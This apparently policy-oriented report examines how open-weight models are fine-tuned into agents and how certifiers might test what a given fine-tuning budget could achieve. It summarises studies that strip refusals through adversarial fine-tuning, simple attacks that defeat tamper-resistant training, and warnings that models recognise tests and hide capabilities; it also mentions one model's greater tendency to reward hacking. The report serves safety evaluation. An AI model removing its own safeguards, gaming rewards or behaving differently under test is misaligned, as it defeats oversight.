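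In both studies, the models came from the same original. According to *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025), the method usually fails otherwise, because models with different pretraining store the same skill in different places. Even within one family, conflicting changes do more damage the further the models have drifted apart, according to *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025). Park (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoids the problem by recording what a skill does instead of which weights changed, then fitting a correction to the new model's last layer. Transfer from another model kept 74% to 80% of the gain available from the new model's own training. It is not yet known whether a correction to the last layer could transfer a behavior that spans a hundred steps.

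### What a shared adapter needs and what it reveals

An adapter works as intended only with the model it was trained on, because BA is a correction to that model's weights. It won't load on a model whose matrices are a different size, and on an unrelated model with matrices of the same size, it adds something close to noise. A closely related model may be an exception, for the same reason that task arithmetic can work within a model family, but none of the studies above tested an agent adapter on one.

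A user can load the adapter next to the unchanged model at run time, as Laskar and colleagues did with a public program called vLLM, or add BA to the weights permanently and save an ordinary model. With the first method, one server can hold a single copy of the model and many adapters, and apply a different adapter to each request. The same copy could then answer one customer's questions as a tool while it repairs another customer's code as an agent.

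Public software makes the files easy to produce. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to repeat the Thinking Machines experiments with Hugging Face's training library. *ToolBrain* (2025), a framework for training tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, has built-in support for adapters.

At least one research group has released an adapter trained for agent work. *AgentLTL* (2026), which studies whether agents follow required procedures when they use tools, trained it by reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The settings it reports from the file's metadata are a rank of 8, the scaling constant, the dropout used in training, and the two kinds of attention matrix that the adapter changes. A program uses these settings to attach the file, but they don't show what the adapter was trained to do. A user can learn that from any description the publisher supplies,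 or by attaching the adapter and observing the model.

An inspector could often tell from a merged model's weights that someone used an adapter, but not what the adapter was for. Subtracting the original weights from the merged ones gives back BA, whose rank, apart from rounding errors, is no higher than the adapter's. Full fine-tuning would be very unlikely to produce a change of such low rank. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that training with adapters also creates strong new directions in the weights that full fine-tuning does not.

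### A certified file with an attachment

An adapter loaded at run time doesn't change the model file that a release certificate covers. The weights would still match the certified version byte for byte, even if the model and adapter together worked as an agent. Because an adapter produces no output without its model, a certifier would have to test the two together, and a publisher can release a new adapter years after the model. A rule that covers only complete models would miss adapters, and one that includes them must assign responsibility to the person who trained the adapter, the site that hosts it or the person who attaches it.

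The evidence that a downloaded adapter can turn a tool into a capable agent is still indirect. Adapters improve single tool calls in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and weight differences have transferred agent behaviour between related models of three to eight billion. The *TimeWarp* result gives some reason to doubt that adapters work as well on long tasks, though its settings may explain it. None of these studies added an adapter to a model that could not act and compared how many long tasks it finished with the number finished by a fully fine-tuned copy. A certifier could run that experiment for the price of one training run. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a well-trained adapter can do most of what full fine-tuning can.

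## What agents have third parties made from general open models since 2023?

Third parties have been making agents from open models since at least 2023. The effect of their training is easiest to see in the earliest cases, which started from the chat versions of Llama 2. Meta released these models in July 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and unlike many recent open models, they had little or no training as agents. By October, two research groups had published agents made from them.

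### Two conversions of Llama 2

*AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher on six kinds of task, including the household game ALFWorld, online shopping, database queries and command-line work. The team kept 1,866 runs from about 35,000 tasks, and nearly all of those runs were fully successful. They were about five turns long, whereas the software runs that Ahmad and colleagues published in 2026 average between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the teacher and scaffold. Agent runs made up a fifth of the training mix, and ordinary chat conversations made up the rest.

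Before training, the 70-billion-parameter chat model completed 6% of the household tasks and answered none of the questions that required searching a database of linked facts. It mostly failed by repeating itself or giving invalid commands. In one example, a function call returned an error, and the model told the user to write the function. After training, it completed 86% of the household tasks and scored 47.0 on the linked-facts questions. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks and scored 52.1 on the questions.

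The model had trained on those kinds of task. Zeng and colleagues also tested the models on six other kinds, including science experiments and a card game, and scaled the scores so that the models averaged 1. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.51 to 1.40, just below GPT-3.5's 1.49 and well below GPT-4's 2.13. On realistic websites, it went from completing 0.6% of tasks to 3.8%, while GPT-4 completed only 6.3%.

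The smaller models learned specific tasks but gained little general ability to act as agents. On unfamiliar tasks, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 before this training, 0.09 after training on agent runs alone, 0.64 after training on chat conversations alone, and 0.67 after training on both. Adding agent runs to the chat conversations therefore made almost no difference. Only the largest model clearly benefited from the agent runs on unfamiliar tasks, scoring 1.40 with them and 0.98 without.

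*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models for a single task, answering questions with a Google search tool. The training data was 500 successful GPT-4 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The seven-billion-parameter model went from 14.8% to 26.2% of answers exactly right, and the 13-billion-parameter model from 21.2% to 34.4%. In the same scaffold without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 31.4% and GPT-4 scored 42.0%. GPT-4 scored higher, at 45.0%, when it reasoned without searching, so a high score on this benchmark is only weak evidence of agency.

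Training took little compute. Chen and colleagues trained most of their models as adapters on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, at 5.4 examples a second. If an example is one run, a pass over all 500 takes about a minute and a half. The Llama models needed 500 runs to learn the format for actions; 100 or 200 were too few. Full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter model reached 30.2%, four points more than the adapter, but used four data-centre processors.

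The two projects showed that training on a few hundred to two thousand recorded runs could take a chat model from almost no success on short tasks to GPT-3.5's level. Zeng's team suspects that Llama 2 already had the ability and needed only training to use it, which would explain why so few examples helped so much. Neither project produced an agent that most people could have left to do real work unsupervised.

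### Software agents from one family of models

Published conversions have since focused mainly on software. To compare its own agents with others of the same size, Ahmad's team lists 12 agents that other groups trained from 32-billion-parameter models. All 12 started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Six used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, four used Qwen3-32B, and two used Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a pure text predictor. The list includes DeepSWE and SERA, and SkyRL-Agent also began with Qwen3-32B. Scores on SWE-bench Verified range from 20.6% for SWE-Gym to 62.4% for both OpenSWE and KAT-Dev, though the groups used different scaffolds and context windows.

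Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the closest successor to the Llama 2 chat models for testing whether training can turn a general model into an agent. It writes code competently on request, but as an agent it solved only about 7% of the benchmark's tasks. Ludwig and colleagues raised that to 62.2%. This gain is much larger than the 2023 projects achieved on unfamiliar work, and the tasks are longer and closer to what programmers do.

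Newer models start much higher, at 24.4% for Qwen3-32B and 51.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Starting scores on website tasks have risen too. Qwen3.5-9B, as released, completed 31.0% of WebArena tasks, about five times the rate Zeng's team measured for GPT-4 on the same benchmark in 2023. The test settings differed, but probably not enough to account for that gap.

Lù and Reddy also trained the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which could barely act as an agent when Alibaba released it. Its score on WebArena rose from 3.1% to 9.2%, but it completed none of the longer office tasks before or after training. Very small models may therefore still be hard to turn into general web agents, even with a strong modern teacher.

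### A commercial agent on a borrowed model

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in agents. On 19 March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss", and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's site, names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

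*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in close copies of real Cursor sessions, where the model used the same scaffold that customers use.

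Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 depends heavily on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7% for Composer 2, but Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own scaffold, which would leave a gain of only 0.7 points. Cursor argues that its private test is more realistic because the typical task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the public benchmarks. Training in the scaffold used for the private test would also help Composer 2's score on it.

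Cursor turned Kimi K2.5, a general agent, into a specialised one. Kimi K2.5 already solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, according to figures Ahmad's team collected, so it was not a tool in the sense that matters for certification.

For a certifier, the most useful part of the report is its account of how Cursor chose its starting model. The team compared Kimi K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of a file through many edits, and how well each predicted Cursor's private code. It deliberately ignored agent benchmarks because it finds them less predictive of the final result when "agentic and long-horizon capabilities can drastically change during the RL stage". So a company with money at stake gave no weight to the kind of score that a release certificate would probably rest on. The report gives no data to show that agent benchmarks are less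 predictive, and the claim may not hold for weaker models, since all three candidates were already capable agents.

Cursor's run is also relevant to Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning did not extend what a model could already do given many attempts. Cursor reports that its agent's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training, and concludes that the model was learning new solutions. This is some of the first evidence from agents at this scale, but several attempts are too few to settle what happens with a hundred or more.

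Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, which would mean that Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot did. Pretraining a model this large costs millions of dollars, so building a product that competes with the best closed models almost certainly cost Cursor far more than the few hundred thousand dollars that scaling up the small public runs would suggest.

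Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. Cursor says 85% of the computation went into its own additional training, almost six times Moonshot's share. That is nearly double what Cursor used for Composer 2, if it counted the same way both times. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports the company's warning that the new model was more prone to reward hacking, after training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

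The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported in June that Cursor, by then part of SpaceX, was training its next model from scratch instead of building on an open one, using ten to twenty times as much computation as for its earlier models.

### What the derivative counts leave out

Published projects are a small part of what people do with open models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted more than two million public models by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). A derivative is a model made by modifying someone else's released weights, and the site links many derivatives to their originals. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses these links to measure which models people build on. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives and Google's have 82,506, and people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day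 in the first seven months of 2026.

These numbers depend on the method of counting. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that, as of mid-2025, over 113,000 models used Qwen as their base but over 200,000 carried a Qwen tag. The two Hugging Face reports are also hard to reconcile. At 180 models a day, the increase from 113,000 to 151,448 would take seven months, leaving no growth for the second half of 2025, so Hugging Face probably changed its method or gave an imprecise date for one of the figures.

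These totals don't show how many derivatives are agents. Many are quantised copies, which store the same weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on smaller machines. The account Unsloth, the third-largest source in the later report, publishes such copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. A search for the word "agent" in model descriptions would miss agents with poor descriptions and catch models that make only single tool calls. The totals also exclude companies that keep their modified weights private, as Cursor does. A regulator could use the counts to see which original models people build on most, but not to estimate how often they turn one into an agent.

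### Who converts, how soon, and from what

The table gives representative cases in time order. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Date | Modifier and agent | Original model | Method | Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chen and colleagues, FireAct | Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | Imitation, 500 runs | Questions with web search | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| October 2023 | Zeng and colleagues, AgentLM | Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | Imitation, 1,866 runs plus chat data | Games, shopping, databases and others | 0.51 on unfamiliar tasks | 1.40 |
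| Late 2024 | SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Software | About 7% | 20.6% |
| 2025 | Together AI and Agentica, DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | Software | 23% | 42.2% |
| 2026 | Shen and colleagues, SERA | Qwen3-32B | Imitation | Software | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| 2026 | Ludwig and colleagues, SWE-HERO | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Software | About 7% | 62.2% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5, 1.04 trillion | More pretraining, then reinforcement learning | Commercial coding | 36.0% | 61.3% |
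| April 2026 | Lù and Reddy | Qwen3.5-9B | Imitation | Websites | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| June 2026 | Ahmad and colleagues, Open-SWE-Agent | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Imitation | Software | 51.6% | 61.7% |

Most of the groups known to have turned open models into agents are university groups, research institutes and AI companies, partly because such groups publish their work. Criminals would not publish, and a firm that fine-tuned an agent for its own office would have little reason to. The identity of Cursor's base model became public only because outsiders looked into it, so other products may be built on open models that nobody has identified.

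The first published agent has tended to appear within two or three months of a model's release. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and both conversions in October. DeepSWE appeared about two months after Qwen3-32B. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2.5 dates from February 2026, and Cursor was selling its version by 19 March. Somebody may have made an agent from any of these models earlier without announcing it. Researchers were still setting records in 2026 with Qwen2.5 models from 2024. A certifier would therefore have only weeks before the first conversion, and a model's best conversion could come years later.

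Third parties now rarely need to start from a tool model, because they can download a working agent and specialise it. The exceptions are research projects such as OpenSWE, which start from a pure base model to see what their data can do. The scarcity of recent tool-to-agent conversions is therefore weak evidence that they are hard. If regulation made developers publish only tool-like models, demand for conversion would return. The closest precedents would then be the agents made from the Llama 2 chat models and from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their results differ largely because teachers, data and starting models improved over three years.

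## How can a model be tested for what a given fine-tuning budget would make of it?

In late 2024, a certifier could have tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as an agent, found that it solved about 7% of SWE-bench Verified, and correctly classified the released weights as a tool. By 2026, other people had trained the same weights to solve 62.2%. To predict this, the certifier would have had to estimate what the weights could become with a given fine-tuning budget.

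### Capability under a budget

Let θ stand for the released weights and m for any way of modifying them, whether by further training, an adapter, a merge with another model, a new scaffold or several of these together. Let S be the share of a fixed set of tasks that the modified system completes. The certifier wants to know

C(B) = the highest S(m(θ)) over every m that costs at most B

C(0) is the score that the released model reaches with the best free scaffold. C(B) can't fall as B rises, because anything a person can do with $100 she can also do with $1,000. Starting from Qwen3-32B, SERA's runs with downloaded trajectories scored 33.5% on SWE-bench Verified for about $22 and 46.6% for about $900, so the true curve passes through or above those points.

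Evaluators have not settled on a unit for the budget B. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists tokens, training steps, compute and effort among the measures in use. A dollar amount captures much of this, but a single total does not separate adaptation from deployment, a distinction drawn in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025). A modifier pays once for adaptation, such as training, which improves the agent on every later task, but pays for extra attempts at deployment again with each new task. A certifier should therefore fix both amounts, for instance $1,000 for training and $1 per task for deployment.

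Tests can only give a lower bound on C(B), because an evaluator tries some modifications out of a practically unlimited number, and one she didn't try may work better. The bound may be far below C(B) if she picked a poor learning rate or if a better recipe appears next year. The model's own behavior can also cause an underestimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

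If an evaluator trains twenty versions of a model and reports the highest score, some of that score is luck. She should test the winning version again on fresh tasks before calling its score a lower bound on what the fine-tuning budget can achieve.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Tampering tests do come closer to the worst case, but they also give only a lower bound, since a more skilled modifier may do better.

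### A seven-figure adversary

OpenAI ran such a test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test, which used the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b. The paper assumes an adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a compute budget of, say, seven figures in dollars. To simulate this adversary, the researchers continued the model's reinforcement learning on the system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Their own runs may have cost more or less than the assumed budget.

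The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and when the tuning was mild, it kept its score on a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. On one test, the released model had scored 0 because it refused, while the modified model passed the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On the internal tests, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and lower on the rest. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek-R1-0528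 with browsing.

Training for cybersecurity had little effect. The model practised on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, and its score on harder, professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five emulated networks, where an agent must chain many steps together, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Imitating a stronger model's successful runs and choosing among several candidate actions at each step added no more than four points.

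Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between biology and cybersecurity to what the training could add. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the browser rarely helped with them. Most of the failures they saw had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made malformed tool calls, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. The researchers were not surprised that specialist training did not fix these faults, because the model had already been trained extensively in general agentic skills.

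The study's main limitation for certifying a tool model is that OpenAI started from a model that was already an agent and asked how much more dangerous it could become in two subjects. A certifier starts from a model that may never have learned to manage a long task, and the conversions described earlier show that such models can improve a great deal in the same habits that gpt-oss failed to gain. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI self-improvement, which depends heavily on agentic ability. Wallace and colleagues left it out because the model was not close to the danger level and they thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise such abilities much. That may be true of gpt-oss, but they did not test it.

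They say they may have undershot the maximum because their training sets were small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, and their scaffolds were basic. The study also reports results for one large assumed budget, so it doesn't show how much of the biology gain a person with $1,000 could have achieved.

### Thirty-six dollars

Wei and colleagues asked what an attacker could do with eight GPU-hours on H100s, which they price at under $36, and no help from a stronger model. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in an existing public scaffold. They used 54 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students to develop improvements and held back 36 for testing. On a single attempt, the unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles.

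They tried five ways of spending the budget: repeating attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, having it redesign its scaffold, and training it on its own successes. The best one raised the score by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to above 81%, or about eight more puzzles out of 36. With only 36 puzzles, a 58% success rate has a standard error of about eight points, so the choice of puzzles alone could easily move the score by that much, and sometimes more.

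Rewriting the prompt gave the largest gain, ahead of simply repeating the attempt. Both methods work only where an attacker can start again from the same state, as with a file on her own computer. Many real systems lock an account or raise an alarm after a few failures. Against such systems, the attacker has one attempt and must improve the agent beforehand. This uses more compute than repetition because it requires practice tasks, trial runs and evaluation.

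In a tiny training experiment, Wei and colleagues had the model attempt the 54 development puzzles once, then fine-tuned it on the 33 successful runs. After five passes, it beat the original on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. After ten passes, it did better on a single try at the development puzzles, but its attempts were less varied, so it gained less from repeated tries. An evaluator who compares versions only on single attempts could therefore pick the wrong one.

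### Why a small budget seemed to buy more than a large one

Wei and colleagues got a large gain in hacking for $36, while OpenAI got almost none when it simulated an adversary with a seven-figure budget. Much of the difference comes from the baselines. Wei and colleagues measured their gain against a single attempt. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so its score before training already included most of what repetition can add.

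The models and puzzles also differed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had little agent training, while gpt-oss had a lot. The $36 was spent on school-level puzzles, which gpt-oss already solved well without modification. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once.

A modest budget thus improves a model most when its developer has not already made the easy improvements. A tool-like model that already writes good code is close to this case, so the gpt-oss result is not good evidence that fine-tuning would leave it a tool. Eight GPU-hours would not be enough to show its limit either, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's later gains on software repairs took about 300,000 recorded runs rather than 33.

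### What developers test before release

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most technical reports for such models mention no tampering tests, and there is no standard procedure for running them. Wei and colleagues surveyed earlier cybersecurity evaluations, including the published safety reports for the closed models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these evaluations varied the number of attempts or steps, but none trained the model on its own successes or let it refine its prompts.

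Later releases show more caution but no clear second case of such testing. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present this as a model of staged release. In their framework, worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning are a necessary step before the weights are released, but they don't report any such fine-tuning of GLM-5.3.

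Thinking Machines released the full weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers could fine-tune it on the company's own service from the start. The company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits it to staged releases and robust safety testing, though the testing doesn't have to include adversarial fine-tuning. In *Inkling* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

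*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would help a certifier a little. On it, a developer states whether testing confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the model's safeguards, and how little extra training is enough to weaken them. The second entry gives one point on a curve of training budget against its effect on the model. But the effect it records is the loss of a safeguard, and to certify a model as a tool, a certifier would need to know how little extra training is enough for it to gain an ability.

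### A protocol for a tool certificate

A certifier could start by assigning a budget to each of the four kinds of modifier that Tse and colleagues describe. Their framework doesn't include dollar figures, so the ones here are illustrative and based on published training costs.

| Modifier | Adaptation budget | What the evaluator should try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Nothing | The best free scaffolds, plus any adapter that already fits the model |
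| Skilled developer with one machine | $5,000 | Imitation of public trajectories, with adapters and with full fine-tuning |
| Professional team | $100,000 | New trajectories from a strong open teacher, reinforcement learning in public environments, merging with related agents |
| Well-resourced actor | $1 million or more | The developer's best internal methods, further pretraining, new environments |

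These levels don't stay separate for long after release. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can publish its modified model, and ordinary users can then run it without any skill. The first conversion may cost $100,000 and each copy almost nothing. The ordinary user's row is therefore informative only until someone publishes a converted model, and the certificate should depend on the largest budget that someone willing to publish is likely to have.

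The tasks should include software repair, where public environments are plentiful, and at least one field where they are scarce. Some should take a hundred steps or more, since short tasks are a poor test of whether a user could leave the agent unsupervised. The evaluator needs a development set for choosing among versions and a separate test set that she uses only once. The test set has to be large, because at a 30% success rate the standard error is about two percentage points with 500 tasks and nearly eight with 36. She should also check that the modified model has kept its general abilities. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) applies a similar standard to attacks on safeguards, and doesn't count one as successful if the model loses its fluency or usefulness.

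At least two teams should run the test, one from the developer and one from outside. The developer's staff know the model and have the best training software, which is why OpenAI's study is valuable, but the developer also gains from a low score. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their defences against fine-tuning withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, while independent teams have usually broken even the best within several hundred steps. In the same way, evaluators who hope for a low score probably underestimate what a model can learn.

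An evaluator can stop testing early only if the model fails certification. If the certificate requires that no modification within the budget lets the model complete half of the tasks, one confirmed result above 50% is enough to refuse it. A result below 50% isn't enough to grant it until the evaluator has spent the budget on several different methods. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. The same applies to training, though a plateau in one method doesn't imply a plateau in others. Together AI's reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B, for example, stalled after an imitation warm-up but not without one. A fixed number of training steps is a poor stopping point because whoever actually modifies the model can choose to train for longer.

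The certifier then has to allow for methods that don't yet exist. She could estimate the allowance by backtesting, which means fine-tuning an older model with only the recipes available at its release and comparing the result with what people have since achieved. As a rough example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored about 42 points higher with SWE-HERO's 2026 recipe than with SWE-Gym's from late 2024. A thorough evaluator in 2024 would have done better than SWE-Gym, so the allowance for a careful test should be smaller, though nobody has measured by how much. If the limit were 50% and the allowance even 30 points, a model would have to score below 20% in testing. Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% on the day of its release. By that standard, few recent open models that are good at programming would qualify as tools.

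Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the tests when the training data, the training methods, the model's tool use or the mode of release changes. Once a model's weights are published, the changes that matter are made by other people, such as the release of a stronger teacher or 45,000 new environments. A new test can show that the old certificate is wrong, but the weights can't be recalled, so the allowance for such changes has to be made before release.

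### Cost, secrecy and a moving baseline

The test costs the evaluator more than B, because she has to try many methods that each cost up to B, while a later modifier can copy whichever worked. Ten attempts at the skilled developer's level would cost up to $50,000, which most companies able to train a large model could afford. Ten at the top level would cost $10 million or more. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and say that researchers don't yet know which attacks are redundant. Testing a smaller model from the same family would be cheaper but could mislead, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous capability in larger models. Tse and colleagues would instead match the effort to the model, with the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and a simplified version for those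 well below. That is sensible for biology or hacking but suits agency less well, because most known conversions into agents have used modest models.

Publishing a successful test could also give its method to the people whose misuse of the model it is meant to anticipate. Wallace and colleagues withheld the modified weights and released only a high-level description of their process, judging that the value of this openness outweighed the remaining risk. But outsiders can't check a negative result without the details, and the cybersecurity result was close to negative. The conflict between limiting misuse and letting others check the results is milder for general agency than for biology, because the methods for making software agents are already public. An evaluator could publish the budget curve and the kinds of method she used, and give the full settings to a second team under a confidentiality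 agreement.

The objection about baselines is more serious. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because other open models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. It compared its fine-tuned model with rivals it had not fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. By the reasoning behind that release, a model that people can turn into an agent adds little risk if they can already download a better agent, and at present they usually can. Almost any release would pass such a test. Each release that passes also raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could reach a level that nobody would have approved in one step. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and recommend also considering absolute risk. A tool certificate makes sense only on an absolute scale, because it describes what a model is and could become,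 whatever else is available to download.

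## Can an open model be built so that it resists becoming an agent?

A developer who wanted a tool certificate could try to build a model that gains little agency even from extensive fine-tuning. Researchers have tried for several years to build open models that withstand retraining, but mostly to stop them from giving out dangerous knowledge or complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues, who reviewed this research, say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make undoing them harder. By that standard, a defence should be measured by how much work it adds for anyone modifying the model.

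### Leaving the material out

The best results so far come from filtering the text a model first learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

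The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the harder of two tests of the biology that had been filtered out, they scored at about chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the science missing from their training, and the models' knowledge of it stayed low. Defences that developers add after the initial training failed far sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo it, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

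O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. They expect the training data to be the real obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents from a collection that cost its creators more than $200,000, including its tests.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often increased the models' scores on the biology tests. The models were small and not instruction-tuned, and filtering may not work as well on other models. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

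### Training against the modifier

Other defences start from a finished model and prepare it for tampering. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates the modifier's work. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model for a few steps on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would do less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain a well-known method of this kind, called TAR. Its objective is roughly

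loss = E[H(attack(θ))] + λ × U(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and H for how harmful they then are. E averages over the simulated attacks, U measures the loss of ordinary usefulness, and λ sets how much that loss counts.

Self-destructing training aims instead to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, which is the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest, and let g_b be the gradient on ordinary examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights a small distance η against g_h, which changes the loss on ordinary examples by about

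−η × (g_b · g_h)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the loss on ordinary tasks rises and the model gets worse at them. The SEAM method trains the model to make the gradients as nearly opposite as possible.

Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning succeed against models protected by TAR or SEAM. The attacks' success rate rose from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%. Both defences assume that a modifier has to teach the model something harmful, but the model has usually learned it already in pretraining. They propose also simulating one of the simple attacks during training, and report that adding this step to existing defences lowers the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, which leaves it far above that of a model nobody has attacked. They also recommend that evaluators test defences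 against other attacks as well as fine-tuning, and that developers remove harmful knowledge rather than rely on refusals.

Each group had tested its defence in its own way, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 for harmful compliance under at least one attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

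The version protected by TAR had the lowest worst-case score of the five, 0.12 below the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR model and found a similar loss, from 68.0% to 47.4% on an easier test.

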